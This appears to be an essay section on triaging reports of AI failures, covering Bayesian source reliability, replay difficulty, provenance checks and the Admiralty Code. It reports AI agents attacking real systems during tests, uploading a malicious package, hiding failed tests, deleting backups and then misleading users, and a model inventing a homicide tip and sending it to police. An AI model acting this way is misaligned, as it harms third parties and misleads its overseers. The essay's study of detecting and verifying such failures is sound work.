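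An unlikely report can lower trust in its source by less if the reasons for trusting the source are connected with the claim. Bovens and Hartmann consider an instrument with a 26% chance of being reliable that reports something with a prior probability of 10%. If the instrument's reliability is unrelated to the claim, the report lowers its chance of being reliable to about 7%. If the theory behind the instrument is more likely to be right when the claim is true, that chance falls only to just under 18%. The same could apply to a monitoring tool designed on the assumption that models sometimes hide their reasoning, because a true report of hidden reasoning would also support the assumption on which the tool's reliability partly depends.

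Bovens and Hartmann also show that more supporting reports from the same source can make a claim less likely. Suppose a reporter says that a coding agent deliberately hides failed tests, and supports this with weak signs that each appear 30% of the time if the claim is true and 10% if it is false. The triager gives the claim a 50% chance of being true and the reporter a 30% chance of being reliable, and thinks an unreliable reporter would claim to find any given sign 90% of the time. After one sign, the claim's probability is 52.2%. After a second, different sign, it falls to 51.0%, because reporting two unlikely signs suggests that the reporter finds whatever they look for, and the chance that they are reliable drops below 3%.

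The model leaves out deliberate liars. *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources* (Haenni and Hartmann, 2005) compares it with other models, including one in which a source either tells the truth or purposely lies. The philosopher Erik Olsson's model also allows for sources that are wrong more often than right, so their claims are evidence for the opposite. That seems a poor fit for most dishonest flaw reports. Someone who invents a flaw to collect a bounty would send the same story whether or not the system was safe, so the story is no evidence of safety. Bovens and Hartmann's unreliable source, with a high value of a, describes this person well enough.

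### Doubting the reliability figures

Triagers may also doubt the figures they have for a source. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, give the example of an email in which a work acquaintance asks for money, a request so unlikely that the recipient may suspect a scam. In their model, a person gives some weight to the stated probabilities and the rest to an alternative explanation, so a message that is unlikely whether or not the claim is true changes the person's belief much less than the stated probabilities alone would.

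According to the maker of an automated monitor for AI agents, a common warning appears in 90% of real failures and 2% of harmless sessions, and a rare warning appears in 0.9% and 0.02%. Both have a likelihood ratio of 45. If there is a 10% chance that the maker is wrong and that each warning appears at random in 5% of all sessions, the ratio falls to about 35 for the common warning but to about 2.5 for the rare one, because a malfunction is now the most likely explanation for the rare warning. A triager should therefore check that the monitor is working before acting on a very rare warning, however high its stated accuracy.

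### When a surprising report is true

The fall in trust from 70% to 4% is reasonable if the triager knows nothing else, but it can do lasting damage when the extraordinary report is true. Suppose the reporter next sends an ordinary claim with a prior of 10%. At 70% trust, their word would have raised the probability to 39%. At 4% trust, it raises the probability to only 11%, and a busy triager may close the report. If the second claim is also true, the company would then miss that failure because it never checked the first report.

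If someone checks the surprising claim and finds it true, trust in the reporter under the model is 0.7/0.85, or 82%. The same accurate report can therefore leave trust in the reporter at 4% or 82%, depending on whether anyone checked it. An outside company that accused a developer's model of breaking into its servers in early 2026 could easily have been in this position. The disclosures later that year would have helped such a company even before anyone checked its claim. If they raised the prior from one in 100 to one in 20, trust would fall to 19% instead of 4%.

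Specific detail used to help protect people with surprising but true reports from being disbelieved. An honest witness could copy out the whole session with its tool calls, error messages and timings, while someone inventing the story would have needed hours of skilled work to make all of this consistent. In the model, detail lowers a, the probability that an unreliable person would have sent this report. If only one unreliable reporter in 1,000 would produce such a complete account, a is less than the claim's 1% prior, so the report raises trust in its sender from 70% to 96% and the probability of the claim from 1% to 96%.

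A language model can now write a consistent transcript in seconds. If one unreliable reporter in five would send one, trust in the reporter falls to about 10% and the probability that the claim is true reaches only 11%. In 2025, plausible AI-written reports took up hours of the curl project's volunteers' time, which suggests that fluent technical detail had already lost much of its value as evidence. Details that an outsider can't easily guess, such as the identifier of a real session, still help because the developer can check them against its records, however convincing the rest of the report looks.

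It may be possible to test a source's reliability even when nobody can check its claim. Bovens and Hartmann describe calibration, in which scientists test a dating technique on artefacts whose dates they already know. A company could similarly test an automated tool, or a willing volunteer, on sessions where the company already knows whether the agent misbehaved. These need to include sessions without misbehaviour. Suppose a source has a 30% chance of being reliable and, if unreliable, reports a failure 90% of the time. Correctly flagging two real failures raises the probability that it is reliable to only 35%, but correctly judging one real failure and one harmless session raises it to 83%.

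### Honesty, judgement and observation

A single number for reliability doesn't distinguish between the different ways a source can be wrong. David Schum, who studied how people draw conclusions from evidence, divided credibility into three parts. Veracity is whether sources believe what they say. Objectivity is whether they based that belief on what they observed rather than on what they expected or wanted. Observational sensitivity is whether they could observe accurately. *From Unreliable Sources* attributes this division to Schum and colleagues, who treat a source's competence, such as access to the information, separately.

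The person who reported the deleted backups could fail on any of these. They might have invented the transcript, which is a failure of veracity. They might also lack objectivity. If they already thought AI agents were deceptive, they might sincerely believe that the agent lied about the empty folder when it had only misread an error message. Or their screen might have cut off the line in which the agent asked for permission.

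These failures need different checks. Company logs can show whether the session took place and recover the missing line. A replay can confirm that the agent deletes the folder, but not that it intended to deceive anyone. Even a sender with a perfect record for honesty may be no better than a newcomer at judging a model's intentions, so 40 valid reports about leaked data are weak evidence that the sender is right about intent.

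A reporter can pass on good evidence without understanding it. *From Unreliable Sources* describes an informant who unknowingly carries true information to the other side. Similarly, a user who has never heard of a system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions to a model) may paste in a chat that reveals one. The triager can set aside the user's explanation and still test the chat.

Reliability also falls as information passes from person to person. In the essay's example, a source with a reliability of 0.9 passes on information from someone with a reliability of 0.5, which gives 0.45 overall. If a well-known researcher forwards a stranger's transcript, the researcher's record shouldn't replace the stranger's. The researcher's record matters only to the extent that they checked the transcript or chose carefully which ones to forward.

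### Should an implausible claim lower trust in its source?

Some researchers object to changing trust in a source because of what it claims. *Knowledge through social networks* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2024) describes simulations in which artificial agents tried to work out whether a single claim was true. Some agents adjusted their trust in each source according to how well its reports matched what they already believed. Others assumed throughout that every source was right 66% of the time. The agents that adjusted their trust were hardly more accurate overall, although adjusting helped under some conditions.

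Agents that adjusted their trust in sources were also more likely to polarise, with some ending up almost certain that the claim was true and others almost certain that it was false. Among agents that didn't communicate with each other, only those that adjusted their trust polarised. An early belief lowers trust in sources that contradict it, so their later evidence counts for less, which creates a feedback loop. Von Sydow and colleagues called earlier results of this kind "disastrous", partly because adjusting agents sometimes did worse than those with fixed trust even when their sources were fairly reliable.

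Henderson and Gebharter's *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation* gives an example in which Alice and Bob hear one source support a claim and another deny it. Alice starts out 75% confident in the claim and trusts the supporting source more, while Bob starts at 25% and trusts the denying source more. Alice then rises to 87% and Bob falls to 20%, although both have applied Bayes' rule correctly to the same evidence. Two triagers could diverge in the same way. If each then adjusted their trust in the sources to fit their new belief, a reporter's reputation could depend on which triager was on shift.

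One reply to this objection is that adjusting trust worked somewhat better in von Sydow and colleagues' study when agents began with accurate base rates, though the errors often remained large. *Why Bayesian agents polarize* argues that the polarisation may be rational, and that it arises when agents who adjust trust in this way also allow that a source may be systematically biased. Outcomes are also not always available. Hahn and colleagues note that a witness to a single event, such as a murder, may have no record to count, so the listener has to assume some level of trust or judge the witness partly by how plausible the story is.

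The objection is stronger in triage than in a murder trial, because a company can often find out whether a report was true. A triager can use a claim's implausibility to judge that claim and leave the reporter's record unchanged until someone has tested the claim. This avoids most of the feedback loop, but a few people who send nonsense will have a better score than they deserve for a while.

### Counting reputation twice

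The track-record formula gives the probability that a claim is valid given that this particular person reported it, so it already includes the effect of the person's word. Bovens and Hartmann's model starts from the claim's probability before anyone reported it. A triager who uses the veteran's 68% as the prior in that model, and then enters 68% again as r with a = 0.5, will get 92% without any new evidence. After using the track-record formula, the triager should add only evidence beyond the fact that this person made the report, such as a replay.

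A triager can also count a reporter's reputation twice by letting it affect how they read the evidence. Icard (2024), in *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence*, notes that intelligence officers are supposed to rate a message's credibility independently of its source's reliability, but see the two as strongly correlated. A triager makes the same mistake if they find a transcript more convincing because a veteran sent it, when the veteran's record has already set the starting probability. Adding a platform's reputation score, such as HackerOne's Signal, also counts the record again if the score comes from the same past reports.

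A triager can also count a claim's implausibility twice. In the example with a 1% prior, the correct probability after the report was about 5%. A triager who first lowers trust in the reporter from 70% to 4%, then weighs the same report using the lower figure, will get only 1.1%. The 4% applies to the reporter's next claim, because it already takes this one into account.

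## Testing the evidence in a report

The replay in the examples above was a single test with a known accuracy. Real reports rarely come with such a test, but a triager can usually run several checks. In rough order of effort, they are reading the report for completeness, matching it with the server logs, replaying the input, varying the input and searching for the cause. The easier checks come first partly because the later ones depend on them. For example, if the report doesn't give a model version, an engineer doesn't know which model to use for the replay.

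### Completeness and consistency

A triager looks for the model, version, access route, time, input and output, which many reporting forms fail to collect. These details let somebody test the claim, but they don't make it true, since anyone can fill in a form. An incomplete report can still be true, and Longpre and colleagues note that asking for more information speeds up triage but makes people less likely to submit at all. A triager who is missing one detail should therefore usually ask for it before closing the report.

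The same reading can reveal contradictions. For example, the model version may not have existed on the stated date, or the product may lack the tool the agent supposedly used. A contradiction is stronger evidence against a report than a gap, although honest people also get dates wrong.

### Matching the report with server logs

The developer can use a session identifier, or an account name and a time, to look up the original session. If the backup-deletion transcript matched it, the developer would know that the reporter hadn't altered the text. The developer still wouldn't know whether the agent would do the same again, or why it told the user that the folder had always been empty.

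Failing to find a session is weaker evidence against a report than it may seem. Anthropic first used AI agents to search roughly 141,000 transcripts for cybersecurity tests in which its models had reached the real internet, and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and one of those transcripts contained a fourth incident. Anthropic noticed the omission only while assembling transcripts for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs such as public web addresses and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. This found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

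If the fourth victim had complained after the first search, Anthropic could honestly have replied that it had no record of the intrusion. Anyone who gets that answer should ask which records the search covered.

### Why model failures are hard to replay

A programmer can usually repeat an ordinary software bug by giving the same version of the program the same input. A model can respond differently to what looks like the same input, and *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) traces this to several parts of the system.

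Random sampling is one reason an AI system can behave differently when the same task is run again. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. In Hydari and Iqbal's toy example, the most likely token has a 64% chance of being chosen at a temperature of 1 and an 87% chance at 0.5. Each token then influences all the later ones. In an agent, a few different tokens can lead to a different action, which returns different information and leads to further differences.

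Setting the temperature to zero makes the software always choose the most likely token, but outputs can still differ between runs. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can slightly change the arithmetic results. If two tokens are nearly tied, that may change which one is chosen. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that this noise has a significant effect on probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 but a negligible effect on those close to 0 or 1. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites work in which accuracy on the same set of tasks varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) cites earlier work showing that longer outputs vary more, so long agent sessions are probably among the hardest to repeat.

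The triager may also be replaying only part of the input. A user sees their own message, but the model may also receive a hidden system prompt, memories of earlier chats and documents from a search tool. Web pages and databases change between runs. Hydari and Iqbal recommend logging the full context, each tool call and its result, so that an engineer can feed the recorded results back to the agent instead of calling the tools again.

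The model itself may also have changed. *Stochastic CHAOS* points out that providers can replace the version behind a model's name without announcing it. OpenAI's API has offered a "system fingerprint" to help users track such changes, which makes triage easier if the reporter saved it.

Exact replay is possible under controlled conditions. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes how the company Thinking Machines Lab obtained identical outputs from 1,000 runs of a small open model, with a throughput penalty of about 61.5%. But this method would reproduce a user's session only if the developer had run the original session the same way. Exact replay also can't measure how often a failure happens, because every run gives the same output. To measure that, the triager has to leave the randomness on.

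### How many replays are enough

Suppose a failure occurs in a fraction p of runs. The chance of missing it in one run is 1 − p, and the chance of missing it in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the triager needs this to fall to 5%, which gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

rounded up to a whole number.

| How often the failure occurs | Replays for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance that ten replays miss it |
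|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 35% |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 99% |

A few clean replays, in which the failure does not recur, are therefore weak evidence against a report unless the reporter claims that the failure is common. In the earlier example, one clean replay lowered the probability that the newcomer's report was true from 10% to 1%, but only because a real failure was assumed to recur in 90% of replays. If the newcomer says that the failure happens once in 100 runs, ten clean replays lower the probability from 10% to about 9%, and 299 lower it to about 0.5%.

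The formula also assumes that the replays recreate the original conditions. If the agent deletes the backups only because of something in its memory from an earlier chat, it won't delete them in any of 299 replays without that memory. After ten replays with no deletion, recovering the original context may be a better use of time than running another 289.

For a short chat, even 3,000 replays may be practical, but agent runs can take much longer. The test runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours each, so 299 runs of even the shortest length would take nearly 3,000 hours of running time. Anthropic restarted the models from chosen points in the transcripts instead. This is faster, but it measures how often a model takes a harmful step once it has reached that point, which may be much more often than in runs started from the beginning.

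### Varying the input

If the failure recurs, the triager can find out what it depends on by changing one part of the input at a time. For the deleted backups, the triager could rename the folder, remove the user's custom instructions or reword the order to keep the files. If the deletion happens only when the prompt includes a line asking the agent to play a careless employee, the problem is much narrower than it first appeared.

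Small changes to a test can greatly change its result. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Researchers restarted the model near its harmful actions and added a reminder of which systems it was allowed to access. The model immediately stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing in its context, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. An engineer who tested only the first position might have thought that a reminder nearly solved the problem.

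Anthropic also tried making it more obvious that the model was on the real internet. With this change, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of runs when it was about to commit to its plan, up from about 11%. But it continued to act outside its test environment in about 45% of runs with or without the change. If the engineers had measured only what the model wrote, they would have thought the change had worked.

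An edited transcript may not resemble anything that happens in real use. Anthropic had another model simulate the tools' replies, and warns that these simulations can't perfectly reproduce the original environment. Editing the transcript can show that a particular line changes the behaviour in the test, but that line may not have the same effect in the product.

### One bad output or a systematic flaw

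"The agent deleted my backups on Tuesday" is a claim about one event. A matching log entry can prove it, even if the agent never deletes the backups in any replay. "This prompt makes the agent delete backups" is a claim about how often one input fails, so it needs repeated runs that count both failures and successes. "The agent ignores instructions to keep files" is a claim about many inputs, so it needs tests on a range of tasks that the tester chose before seeing the results. Reviewers at the DEF CON event wanted this sort of evidence.

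A small number of trials leaves a lot of uncertainty about how often a failure occurs. OpenAI's bounty, for example, requires a hijacking to work at least half the time. If a reporter tries an attack ten times, an attack with a true success rate of 40% has a 37% chance of succeeding at least five times, and one with a true rate of 60% has a 17% chance of succeeding fewer than five times. Even with 100 runs, three failures are consistent with a true failure rate from about 0.6% to 8.5%.

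Failures too rare to show up in testing can still matter in a popular product. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that safety tests typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions. They measured the probability that each query would produce a given bad output and found that many queries that usually get safe answers have a small chance of getting a harmful one.

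Jones and colleagues used the queries most likely to fail in a small sample to forecast how bad the worst ones would be in a much larger sample. When they used 900 queries to forecast misuse risks for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. This suggests that a triager could test several hundred variations of a reported prompt to estimate how bad the worst of many more is likely to be. But the method assumes that later queries resemble the sample, and an attacker who learns from each attempt will probably find worse ones.

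A single good output can also mislead. In another of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack after identifying its target as real. When researchers restarted it from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack. Someone who read only the original transcript could have concluded that the model reliably stops once it identifies a target as real.

### Searching for the cause

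Once engineers know the cause of a failure, they know what to fix and which other products may have the same problem. But finding the cause can take specialists weeks, and an early answer may be wrong.

In July 2026 Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models, because the models had written that they were in a simulation while attacking real systems. In September it withdrew this explanation. Researchers had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from its incident without the surrounding context, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only 1% of its actions. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards continuing the task, and said it should not have made such strong claims based on the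 model's statements.

Users often ask a chatbot why it did something and paste the answer into their report as proof. That answer is another output of the model, so the triager should treat it as a hypothesis to test.

Anthropic also reviewed its training data and used tools that examine a model's internal activity, but it could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning. Nobody doubts that the incidents happened, so a report can be valid long before anyone can explain the failure. A company that expects reporters to supply the cause will reject many reports of real failures.

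### Forged screenshots and invented detail

A screenshot is weak evidence because anyone can change the text of a web page in their browser before taking it, and the image file will show no sign of editing. Cropping is even easier and can remove the instruction that caused the output. A video has the same weaknesses and takes longer to check. GitHub's *How is the bounty reward determined?* allows reporters to attach videos but still requires written steps to reproduce the bug.

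Provenance checks are meant to establish where a file came from and whether anyone has changed it. One method uses a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. If somebody independent recorded the hash on 1 June, a matching hash today shows that the file hasn't changed since then, but the reporter could have invented it before then. A digital signature from the developer's server would be much better evidence, because the reporter couldn't create one.

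Machine-written reports are harder to judge because they can mix true details with invented ones. GitHub's *Raising the bar* asks researchers to check the output of scanners and AI assistants before submitting it, and to keep reports short, because padding hides the finding. A triager can start by checking one specific detail, such as whether the function or error message in the report exists. If it doesn't, the whole report may be invented, or an AI assistant may have embellished a real experience. Asking for the original output, without the assistant's summary, would often show which happened.

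### GitHub's demonstration rule

GitHub published new requirements for its bug bounty program in May 2026, after a sharp increase in reports that showed no real security impact. A complete report must now include a working demonstration of what an attacker could achieve. GitHub treats a report as incomplete if it says that a bug "could lead to" something without showing that it does.

This rule has important advantages. It applies equally to newcomers and famous researchers, and it moves some of the work of testing from the company to the reporter. GitHub notes that other programs facing the same surge in reports have shut down, which excludes all reporters.

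But GitHub's rule works because an attacker can normally repeat an exploit. Many people harmed by AI systems can't repeat what happened to them, or shouldn't try. Someone whose chatbot encouraged a delusion can't safely have the conversation again. Someone whose backups were deleted may have no others on which to reproduce the failure. A job applicant who suspects that a screening model treats a whole group unfairly can see only their own rejection. If an AI developer applied the rule to reports like these, it would exclude people with direct experience of the harm and favour those with the technical skill to demonstrate a failure.

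Demonstrating a failure doesn't help when the disagreement is about who is responsible for it. If a user gives an AI tool a document containing hidden instructions and the tool follows them, GitHub generally considers this the user's responsibility because the user chose to trust the document. OpenAI's safety bounty, by contrast, covers text that hijacks a victim's agent.

GitHub wrote its rule for security bugs, where it seems reasonable. For reports of harm, a developer could ask for the account, the approximate time and permission to open the session, then run the replay itself. This would take the developer more work per report than GitHub's approach, but the person harmed would only have to provide what they already have.

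### The Philadelphia tip

A false report can still be evidence of an AI failure. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic had assigned the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Writing as a witness, Claude claimed to recall seeing "someone matching the description" in the area. The tip was entirely made up. It was marked as spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators.

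Two quick checks would have exposed the false homicide tip that Claude sent to Philadelphia police. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the name and contact fields were blank. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the web page contained no description of the killer for anyone to match. The tip named a real street, but Claude had taken it from the page, so it didn't show that the sender knew anything about the case.

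The tip was worthless as information about the murder, and disregarding it was correct, but it was important evidence about Claude because a model had invented testimony and sent it to the police. Anthropic had a record of this in its test logs but didn't find it until 28 September, 72 days later. *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Novaknown attributes the late discovery to the order of Anthropic's review, which started with cybersecurity tests and left lower-risk ones until last.

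An invented report in an AI developer's queue may have come from the developer's own agent, and the developer can check its logs for the session that produced the text. A triager who closes such a report as false should still tell the team responsible for the agent.

Anthropic says Claude seems to have been producing example content for its task. Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. A clearer instruction might have prevented the tip, but may not be enough in general. In a related test, Anthropic told Claude to stop before the final step, and Claude still submitted the form several times, apparently because it expected another confirmation page.

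Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. The tip did little harm partly because it happened to go to spam. Otherwise, detectives might have spent time looking for a witness who didn't exist. A triager should record what the model did separately from the harm that resulted, since the same behaviour could do more damage next time.

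### Evidence that only the developer holds

People outside the company usually can't see its server logs, hidden system prompts, version history or other users' sessions. They can run replays through a public interface, but that interface may not use the same system prompt or memory as the product where the failure occurred, so a replay that doesn't reproduce the failure is only weak evidence against the report.

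Anyone testing a reported failure can strengthen their evidence by saving the complete output immediately, with the date and any version information, and by counting every attempt, including those where nothing went wrong. Repeating the test from a second account helps rule out the first account's memory as the cause. Testers can run an open model on their own machines and keep its version and settings fixed, although the results may not apply to a closed model.

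Sometimes the organization on which an AI acted has the best evidence of what happened. The Philadelphia police found the tip in their own records after Anthropic alerted them. A company that suspects an AI agent of entering its servers can also check its own access logs without the developer's help, but it will probably need the developer to confirm which model was responsible.

Developers can also give outsiders access. Anthropic's agreement with METR covers an initial eight weeks and includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interviews with employees, who may share confidential information. Anthropic also published the full Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check its analysis. An ordinary user who reports a failure won't get that much access, but can ask whether the developer found the session, which model version it used and how many replays it ran. A developer's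 failure to reproduce the problem means much more after 3,000 replays with the original context than after three without it.

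## Keeping judgements of the reporter apart from judgements of the report

A triager may read a transcript more generously if they know it came from a famous researcher rather than an hour-old account. Intelligence services have faced this problem since the 1940s. Their main remedy is to grade the source and the information on separate scales.

### The Admiralty Code

British naval intelligence developed the Admiralty Code during the Second World War, and NATO adopted it. An officer gives each report a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of its information. These are shortened versions of the definitions that Icard reproduces:

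| Source | Meaning | Information | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable, with a perfect history | 1 | Confirmed by other independent sources |
| B | Usually reliable, valid most of the time | 2 | Probably true: unconfirmed, but consistent with other information |
| C | Fairly reliable: some doubt, but valid in the past | 3 | Possibly true: agrees with some other information |
| D | Not usually reliable: significant doubt | 4 | Doubtfully true: possible, but no other information exists |
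| E | Unreliable, with a history of invalid information | 5 | Improbable: other information contradicts it |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

Under NATO's doctrine, officers should consider the two grades independently, so the letter for the source's reliability shouldn't influence the number for the information's credibility. The grades can still be correlated across many reports, because reliable sources send true information more often.

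F and 6 mean the officer doesn't know, so they don't belong at the bottom of the scale. With the track-record formula and the earlier figures, a newcomer (F) starts at 10%, while someone who has sent 20 reports, all invalid (E), is at about 3%. Software that sorts the letters alphabetically would wrongly rank the newcomer below the person with 20 invalid reports.

### Grading three AI failure reports

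Here is how a triager might grade two of the earlier examples after some checking, along with a new one:

| Report | Source | Information | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known researcher's email about hidden test failures | Half of earlier reports were valid | No transcript, date or version to check | C6 |
| New account's transcript of deleted backups | No history | The company's logs match it and a replay reproduces the deletion | F1 |
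| Veteran's claim that an agent copied itself to another company's servers | 40 of 50 earlier reports were valid | Network logs show no outgoing traffic in that session | B5 |

The report from the unknown source has by far the best evidence, but a triager who gave each report a single credibility mark could easily rank the veteran's first. The grades also suggest next steps. For the C6 report, the triager can ask the researcher for a transcript, and for the B5 report, check that the network logs cover the right session.

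The number fits AI failures less well than the letter. It measures how well a claim agrees with other information, so the first report of a new kind of failure can get no better than a 4 until somebody checks it, even if it includes a complete transcript. An AI developer using the code would need to count its own logs and replays as independent sources, as in the F1 grade here, and would probably want a separate note on how complete the report is.

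### What officers did with the scales

In 1968 Baker, McKendry and Mace analysed ratings that US Army intelligence staff had given during field exercises. According to Icard, 608 of the 695 ratings (87%) paired matching grades, such as A1, B2 or C3. B2 alone made up 75%, and the staff never used 21 of the 36 possible combinations. Anyone who saw only the letter could have guessed the number correctly 87% of the time, so the second grade added very little information.

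Some of this agreement is to be expected if good sources send good information. Nobody recorded which reports were true, so the data can't show how much agreement would have been right. But three-quarters of all reports probably didn't deserve exactly the same pair of grades. Irwin and Mandel (2019), in *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production*, suggest that B2 is an "accountability sweet spot", a grade that makes information sound valuable without making the officer sound overconfident. A triager who has to defend every grade to an engineering team has the same reason to choose a safe middle grade.

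More broadly, Irwin and Mandel argue that such scales mask subjective judgement instead of guiding it. The code gives no figure for "usually reliable", so two officers can write B and mean different things, while readers see only a precise-looking letter. Irwin and Mandel would replace rigid, all-purpose scales with flexible guidelines suited to the context. For AI reports, these could include asking whether the reporter was in a position to see what they describe.

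A simpler procedure may not fix the problem. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) describes a follow-up by Baker and Mace in which officers on an intelligence course graded practice reports. Their ratings differed from the official answer about 15% of the time for the source and 49% of the time for the information. Giving them a flow diagram of simple questions didn't improve their ratings.

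### How people read the two grades

Samet tested 37 Army captains who were close to finishing an intelligence course. In one task, they saw a report's grade for either the source or the information and estimated how likely each possible value of the other grade was. Ten captains answered as if the grades were unrelated. The other 27 expected them to match, such as a 3 for information from a C source. When asked directly, 24 of the 37 said they could not truly judge the two independently.

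Samet also asked for the probability that an event would happen if a report with a given pair of grades predicted it. These are some of the average answers:

| Information grade | Source A | Source C | Source E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (confirmed) | 96% | 87% | 75% |
| 3 (possibly true) | 74% | 60% | 40% |
| 5 (improbable) | 38% | 25% | 14% |

The captains found a confirmed report from an unreliable source (75%) about twice as believable as an improbable one from a completely reliable source (38%). Lowering the source by two grades had about the same effect as lowering the information by one. The source also made less difference once other sources had confirmed the report. The gap between completely reliable (A) and unreliable (E) sources was 21 percentage points for confirmed reports and 34 for reports that were only possibly true. The earlier replay calculations showed roughly the same pattern,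 with a reporter's record mattering less as the evidence grew.

But these are averages, and the captains disagreed a lot. Their probabilities for "fairly reliable" on its own ranged from 40% to 80%, and of all the combinations, they disagreed most about E1. Triagers will likely see many reports like E1, with good evidence from a doubtful source, so it would help to write a probability beside the letter and number.

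Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of test with 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 members of the public. Each participant saw six pairs of grades, without any intelligence attached, and used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how accurate, informative and trustworthy such information would be and how likely they were to use it. For most questions, participants gave the two grades about equal weight. The analysts rated E1 slightly more accurate than A5, but their accuracy ratings did not differ significantly between less extreme pairs such as A3 and C1.

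Trustworthiness was the exception, because the analysts consistently gave more weight to the source and rated A5 more trustworthy than E1, even though the question was about the information. The public did the same in two of three comparisons. Answers to "How trustworthy is this report?" on a triage form will therefore tend to be opinions about the reporter. "How likely is it that this happened?" is a better question for grading the evidence.

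In both groups, moving from a low to a high information grade also raised ratings less for an unreliable source than for a reliable one. Training doesn't seem to have made much difference, although only 62% of the analysts said they were familiar with the scales.

An earlier study by Mandel and colleagues suggested that when people are asked twice, they judge mismatched grades less consistently than matched ones. Kelly and colleagues found that this result probably came from how that study measured consistency. With a different measure, participants were most consistent when the grades differed moderately. There is therefore no strong reason to avoid grades like F1 out of concern that people can't use them.

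Together, these studies suggest that much of the damage happens when somebody assigns the grades. Kelly and colleagues cite a 1978 study by Miron and colleagues in which people may have used the source's reliability as a cue for the information's credibility, but not the other way round. If a triager gives a vague report a 2 because its sender is rated B, an engineer who later sees B2 will think two separate judgements support the report when there was only one.

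### Discounting too little for a poor source

Separate judgements of the reporter and the report must still be combined. In *The Effect of Data Source Reliability on Intuitive Inference*, Johnson (1974) gave a series of reports from sources of known reliability to 22 soldiers trained to interpret images. For each report, the soldiers chose between two hypotheses and stated the odds. Compared with Bayes' rule, they were generally too cautious, but with the least reliable sources they were generally too confident. They seemed to judge how strong the evidence would be if the report were true, then multiply that by the source's reliability.

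To see why this goes wrong, suppose a warning appears in 90% of sessions where an agent hides a failed test and in 10% of other sessions. A triager who sees the warning directly has evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 in favour of the agent having hidden a failed test. Now suppose the triager has only the report of a user who reads logs correctly 70% of the time and otherwise reports the opposite of what they show.

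If the agent did hide a failure, the user will report a warning with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 66%. If it didn't, the probability is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9, or 34%. The correct likelihood ratio is about 1.9, but multiplying 9 by 0.7 gives 6.3. If the user is right half the time, the report carries no information, so the correct ratio is 1, but multiplying 9 by 0.5 gives 4.5.

A source's reliability can matter a great deal, and people can give it too little weight or too much. The remedy for both mistakes is to grade the evidence without regard to the source, then combine that grade with the source's reliability by calculation.

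### One manuscript under three names

The clearest evidence that an author's name affects how people judge a text comes from academic peer review. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, sent reviewers an economics manuscript by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, a young researcher. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name, some only Inoua's and some no name. The share who recommended rejection was 23% with Smith's name, 48% with no name and 65% with Inoua's.

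The names also affected who agreed to read the manuscript. According to *Pandora's Box*, the team invited 3,300 researchers and 821 agreed. The acceptance rate was 38.5% among those who saw Smith's name in the invitation, 30.7% among those who saw no name and 28.5% among those who saw Inoua's. To separate the names' effect on reviewers' judgements from their effect on volunteering, the team randomly assigned one of the three versions of the manuscript to people who had accepted an invitation without a name.

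The reviewers judged the same manuscript, so its quality can't explain the 42-point gap in rejections. The odds that a reviewer would not recommend rejection were about six times as high with Smith's name as with Inoua's. In the earlier triage example, a complete transcript also multiplied the odds that a report was valid by about six.

A laureate's name may be useful evidence of whether a paper is correct, since laureates' papers may be better on average and a reader can't check every step of an argument. But a review is supposed to tell the editor something about the manuscript that the editor couldn't learn from the name. If the reviewer raises the mark because of the name and the editor then takes the name into account, the author's reputation counts twice.

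The experiment used only one manuscript and an extreme contrast between its authors. Nielsen, Baker and colleagues asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts while varying the authors' country and university (*Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, 2021). They found only weak evidence that either affected the ratings. An employer's name may therefore sway a reader much less than personal fame does, although abstracts also give readers less to judge than whole papers.

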